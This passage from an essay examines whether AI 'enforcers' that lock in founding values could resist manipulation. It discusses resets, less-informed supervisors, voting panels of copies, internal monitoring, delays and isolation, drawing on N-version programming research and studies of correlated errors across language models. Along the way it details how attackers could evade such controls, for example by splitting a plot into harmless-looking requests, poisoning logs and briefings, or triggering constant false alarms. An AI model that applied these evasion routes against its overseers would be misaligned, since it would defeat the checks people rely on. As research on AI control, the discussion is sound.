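Attackers will also get better, and Anderson describes sudden jumps in their number and hostility. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. He adds that a vendor's paid testers are often far worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after its release. An hour of the builders' testing may therefore be worth much less than an hour of the attackers' work.

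If attack effort doubled every ten years, an enforcer whose builders had done 99 times as much testing as the first decade's attackers would have a 99% chance of surviving that decade. If its builders sealed it and did no more testing, its chance of still being unbroken would fall to 50% after about 66 years. If the maintainers kept testing, doubled their effort at the same rate and always did 99% of the searching, the hazard rate would stop falling and stay constant, and the enforcer would have about a 71% chance of lasting 500 years. An enforcer that controlled most of the world's computers might keep such a lead, but one built by two rival powers to uphold a treaty probably could not.

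## Can copies, resets and supervisors make up for models that can be manipulated?

An enforcer that sometimes lapses could still keep its values if the institution around it caught each lapse in time. Finnveden and colleagues describe ways to do this, including resets, panels of copies and supervisors. They mostly had in mind accidental drift, the slow change in an AI's values as it learns about the world. A deliberate attacker is a harder test, because he can study the arrangements and look for an input that gets past all of them.

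### An original that nobody can lose

Founders could store their values in an AI's mind as well as in a text. The Bible's writers recorded too little of what they believed for us to know what they would think of genetic engineering. An AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders could answer new questions long after they died.

Keeping that mind intact would take few resources. Finnveden estimated that a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have a better than 99.9% chance of lasting a billion years if people stored five copies at each of five sites (25 petabytes in total), corrected errors daily and replaced any site they lost. The estimate depends on a working civilisation continuing to maintain the hardware.

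Error correction blocks none of the four routes of manipulation, because a machine can process a lie without any hardware error. If the enforcer believes a forged court order, releases a prisoner and saves the case as a precedent, error correction will preserve the precedent as faithfully as it preserves the constitution. Error correction is still useful because every other safeguard needs an intact original to return to.

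### Starting again every morning

Copies whose work needs little memory, such as checking building permits, could be reset to a well-tested state every day. This would block manipulation that builds up over many days. Ash, the agent that conceded more with each complaint, would have started each morning with no memory of its critic's earlier complaints. Resets also make testing easier, because if no copy reads more than a day's messages, testers don't have to imitate conversations that last for years.

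Resetting a model restores its original weakness along with its original values. A message that fooled one copy can fool the next. Someone whose trick seldom works can try it every day, remembering past attempts that each new copy knows nothing about. The institution could give every copy a log of these attempts, but attackers would then try to plant instructions in it. A log that held only numbers, such as how often each person had asked, would be safer.

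Resets do nothing about threats. The governor still has his bomb the next day.

For new or important questions, Finnveden and colleagues propose starting up a fresh copy of the original as a judge and telling it only what it needs to know. Nobody has had a chance to wear this judge down or plant anything in its memory. But if the founders trained it in 2100 and the case about drones reaches it in 2400, somebody has to brief it on the three centuries it missed. Its verdict may depend on whether the briefing calls the drones "remotely operated equipment" or "the army". An attacker who can influence the briefing could therefore change the verdict without manipulating the judge.

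### Supervisors who know less

Some work can't be done by an AI that is reset every day. An AI that designs vaccines has to learn for months, and what it reads in that time may change it. Finnveden and colleagues propose having it supervised by copies that have read much less. In their example, a researcher spends a long time on a topic, and supervisors who have spent far less time on it must approve every new design. The supervisors may not know whether a design is good, but they could stop a catastrophic one.

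Supervision protects best against manipulation by argument. If a clever essay persuades the researcher that the constitution permits nerve gas, the supervisors haven't read the essay and will see only a request to make nerve gas. The protection weakens if the researcher can explain itself at length, since it might repeat the essay to them.

Supervisors that read little are easier to deceive about facts, though. If an attacker splits a plot into requests for a road closure, a change of guards and a fuel delivery, a supervisor that sees only one of them has no reason to object. Reading more would help it notice the plot but would also expose it to more manipulation.

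Supervisors also need a standard for judging the other copies' behaviour. Each could rely on its own understanding of the constitution, or all of them could check that the copies below them follow one central interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards a central interpreter for complicated values, partly because separate parts of the institution might otherwise develop different values and come into conflict. But an attacker could then change every copy's behaviour by persuading the interpreter once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

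Copies could also test each other. The testers might fall for the same argument as the copy being tested, but even a few suspicious ones could raise an alarm and have every copy reset. If a trick has an independent 90% chance of fooling each of 100 testers, the chance that it fools all of them is about one in 38,000. But if each tester also raises a false alarm 1% of the time, 63% of tests will produce at least one false alarm. Attackers who couldn't fool the testers could still try to set off constant alarms, so that no copy stayed in service long enough to learn its job.

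Software might let supervisors notice a change in an AI's values without hearing the argument that caused it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest monitoring selected parts of a copy's internal activity for signs that its goals have shifted. This would suit an enforcer well, because the argument couldn't spread to the monitor. People would need to be able to read an AI's goals from its internal activity. Finnveden and colleagues think a rich and patient institution could more likely than not learn to do this.

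### Copies that vote

Important decisions could go to a panel of copies instead of one judge. Suppose each copy gets 1% of its decisions wrong. If three copies vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But suppose a tenth of each copy's mistakes are common-cause failures, in which something misleads every copy at once. The panel will then be wrong in at least 0.1% of decisions, however many copies vote.

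| Copies voting | Wrong decisions if mistakes are independent | Wrong decisions if a tenth of mistakes strike every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 101 | almost none | 0.10% |

Going from three copies to 101 hardly helps in the right-hand column. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a defence against drift that is "effectively random", and manipulation isn't random. Attackers would search for messages that mislead every copy, so the copies could share far more than a tenth of their mistakes.

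The institution can make this harder by briefing each copy differently. Copies could hear the arguments in different orders or read summaries by different authors, and some could advise on how to brief the others. Suppose a trick depends on its exact wording and works on 40% of briefings. It would work on a majority of eleven copies about a quarter of the time. If all eleven had to agree, it would succeed about one time in 24,000.

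Requiring unanimity increases mistaken refusals. If each copy independently refuses 5% of good requests, eleven copies will block 43% of them. That rate would be reasonable for approving a successor or altering the reference copy, where a mistaken refusal does little harm, but not for deciding whether to resist a coup.

Briefing copies differently helps only against tricks that depend on how information is presented. A perfect forgery of a court order will look genuine to every copy, whatever sequence the information comes in.

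### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent mistakes. In a method called N-version programming, the finished programs would run side by side and vote. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the mistakes would be independent, using 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students couldn't discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

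The researchers then ran the students' programs through a million random tests and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed.

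About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. All the shared faults in their preliminary analysis occurred at both universities. The most experienced programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Some parts of a problem may be harder than the rest, which would lead people working separately to make mistakes in the same places.

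Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of inaccuracies. Their original claim was only that voting may help less than it would if the programs failed independently, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when a system has to be extremely reliable. An enforcer's founders would face the same problem, because to show that two designs almost never fail together, they would need to run enough tests to measure how often they do.

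### Language models share mistakes too

Copies of one AI have much more in common than those 27 students, and even different companies' models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

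The newest models seem to follow this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers converted this into a number of independent judges:

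$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. For these three models $\rho$ was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a thousand judges would provide only about as much as 1.8 independent judges.

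A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Nobody was attacking these models, so the figures measure shared misunderstandings rather than shared weakness to manipulation. An enforcer's opponents would choose questions that its copies get wrong together. But tricks don't always transfer between models. FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so none of its attacks would have been universal against a panel that needed all three models to agree.

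### Making the judges less alike

Founders could build several enforcers from different designs. The evidence suggests that using different companies' best models achieves little, but Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors. Six leading models provided as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small, openly available models raised this to 3.8. The mixed panel's vote wasn't always more accurate, though. On one of the two test sets, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-company panel, because the small models were often wrong.

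Whether extra judges help an enforcer resist manipulation depends on the voting rule. If the majority decides, gullible judges give an attacker easy votes. If everyone has to agree, adding even a gullible judge can only make a wrongful approval harder, though it will also block some good requests.

Using a different kind of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that the two made correlated errors.

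Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together and then change the parts, rather than relying on chance to make their designs different. An enforcer's builders could likewise search for messages that fool two of its designs at once, then retrain one of the designs. But three designs may also interpret "liberty" differently when none has been manipulated, and lawyers can exploit every such difference.

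### Waiting before acting

Where a wrong action would be irreversible, the enforcer could wait. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The enforcer could similarly leave the nerve gas locked up, keep the old reference copy and go on using the present model.

Delay helps against lies and tricks that rely on haste because it gives other evidence time to arrive. Suppose a plotter says that a nerve-gas plant has become a hospital and asks the enforcer to end inspections. If inspectors he didn't control had a 10% chance each day of discovering the lie, they would discover it during a 30-day wait about 96% of the time. Delay does little against a bad argument that convinces every copy, since they may all still be convinced a month later. Delay is also dangerous in a real emergency, so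 plotters would try to fake one, perhaps by reporting that a rival was about to attack and that only an immediate transfer of command could stop him.

The enforcer could also limit who can send it messages. If only 200 messages a day reached it instead of a million, each could be 5,000 times as likely to cause a lasting break without raising the overall risk. Limiting access helps against all four routes, because a message the enforcer never receives can't trick, persuade, deceive or threaten it. But the enforcer would miss warnings from everyone it had shut out.

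### Ideas the enforcer may not hear

After hearing a certain argument, copies of an enforcer might keep turning against the constitution or disagreeing in ways nobody could resolve. Finnveden and colleagues say that a very cautious institution could then build weak AIs to recognise the argument and keep it out. When a decision depended on the argument, the enforcer would choose an option that would certainly avoid disaster, even though it was probably not the best.

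This would stop arguments the institution had already seen. Attackers would reword them, and could also exploit the ban. A governor hiding missiles could spread the forbidden argument among his neighbours until it appeared in nearly every complaint about him. The filter would then throw out the complaints that mentioned the missiles.

One reader of the paper raised a deeper problem in an online discussion. In the reader's example, a civilisation of AIs exists to maximise happiness, and one of them finds an argument that a new kind of machine produces twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share, so they replace everything they value with the new machines. The reader couldn't see how anyone would design a filter to catch this, since its designers, human or AI, would find the argument convincing too.

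Finnveden replied that an extremely conservative civilisation could give most of its AIs narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and let none do anything that looked like ethics, though he said this seemed like a bad idea. The reader also doubted that technology could advance without philosophy, because people have to settle philosophical questions to use new inventions safely. For example, if a new technology could copy a dying woman's mind, an enforcer couldn't regulate it without deciding whether the copy was a person.

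An institution could avoid such questions by choosing stagnation, but it would have to impose stagnation on everyone, because one province that kept inventing things could disrupt all the others.

### Watching everyone else

An institution can impose its will on everyone only if it is dominant, meaning that nobody else can challenge its military and economic power. Dominance is the best protection against threats and bribes. Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal AIs could do every job the institution needed to survive, so a strike or mutiny by humans couldn't bring it down. At the extreme, it could assign each person an AI that watched them all the time.

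They calculate that in 2022 about $10 an hour would rent at least as much computing power as a human brain uses. Using that much to watch each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold each decade, so after twenty years at that rate the yearly cost would be around $20 trillion.

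They doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space. They also note that a government nobody could overthrow might still let its citizens change it by voting.

The watchers would be a weakness, though. Each would spend all day listening to one person, who could try to manipulate it in private. Daily resets would stop anyone from wearing a watcher down, but eight billion people could each look for a phrase that made their watcher ignore what they were doing. If the watchers had identical weights, a phrase that worked on one would work on all of them.

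Centralisation creates the same kind of risk. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. This would end most plots, because every official would want what Stalin wanted. But if an argument could turn one copy against the regime, it might turn the whole army. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage if the world were highly centralised but not if it were more divided.

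### What isolation costs

Finnveden and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that an AI's stability would depend on what information reaches it. If it doesn't, the enforcer could read freely and would need little of this isolation. If it does, the institution might have to stop dangerous ideas from spreading among the public too, which would take much more surveillance.

Finnveden and colleagues judge it more likely than not that a rich institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Evidence from today's models doesn't support their optimism, since long debates and even ordinary political reading shift the positions models state. But they are discussing systems that the institution has designed for stability, tested at length and surrounded with resets and supervisors, and nobody has yet tested anything like that.

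The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less for ever, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last for ever, he says, but it "consistently rots". He doubts that an AI's values would sit in a separate part of its mind where nothing else could disturb them. He also doubts that one power will take over the world.

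Resets solve part of this problem, because an AI enforcer could be restored to its original state, whereas a firm can't bring back its founders as they were on the first day. But old software usually stops working because the systems around it change, even if every bit is intact. An enforcer perfectly preserved from 2100 could become useless in the same way unless it kept learning about the world.

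According to Finnveden and colleagues, Japan almost completely stopped using guns while it was fairly isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared the foreigners' weapons. A world government would have no outsiders to force such a reversal, so its ban on dangerous knowledge might last much longer, and so might any mistake that the knowledge would have corrected.

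MacAskill worries about those mistakes because he thinks moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify themselves to opponents, and a world dictator would never have to face an opposing view. Finnveden and colleagues raise the related possibility that institutions that kept investigating philosophy would all arrive at much the same values, wherever they started. If so, founders could lock in whatever constitution they liked only by forbidding some of that investigation, which Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would do.

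The reader who described the happiness machines thought that feasibility was the wrong question if lock-in sacrificed too much. A method that worked but lost 99% of the future's potential value would hardly be a success.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing minds would also raise severe ethical problems if the AIs could suffer, although they think designers might be able to build AIs that such treatment wouldn't harm.

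Isolation also gives power to the people or AIs who decide what the enforcer hears. After Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in 1919, his wife Edith decided for months which papers and visitors reached him. He was still president, with the same values as before, but other people had a great deal of control over what he could act on. A plotter who couldn't manipulate an enforcer would try to get the same control over what it hears.

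Founders could reduce that power by using different rules for warnings and requests. Any one of a hundred independent inspectors could send the enforcer a warning, so a plotter would have to silence all of them to hide an army. The enforcer would consider a request to do something irreversible only if nearly all the inspectors approved it. Plotters would then disguise their requests as warnings by reporting a false threat that only the action they wanted could stop. The enforcer would have to send other inspectors to check and, unless the danger was immediate, do nothing irreversible until they returned.
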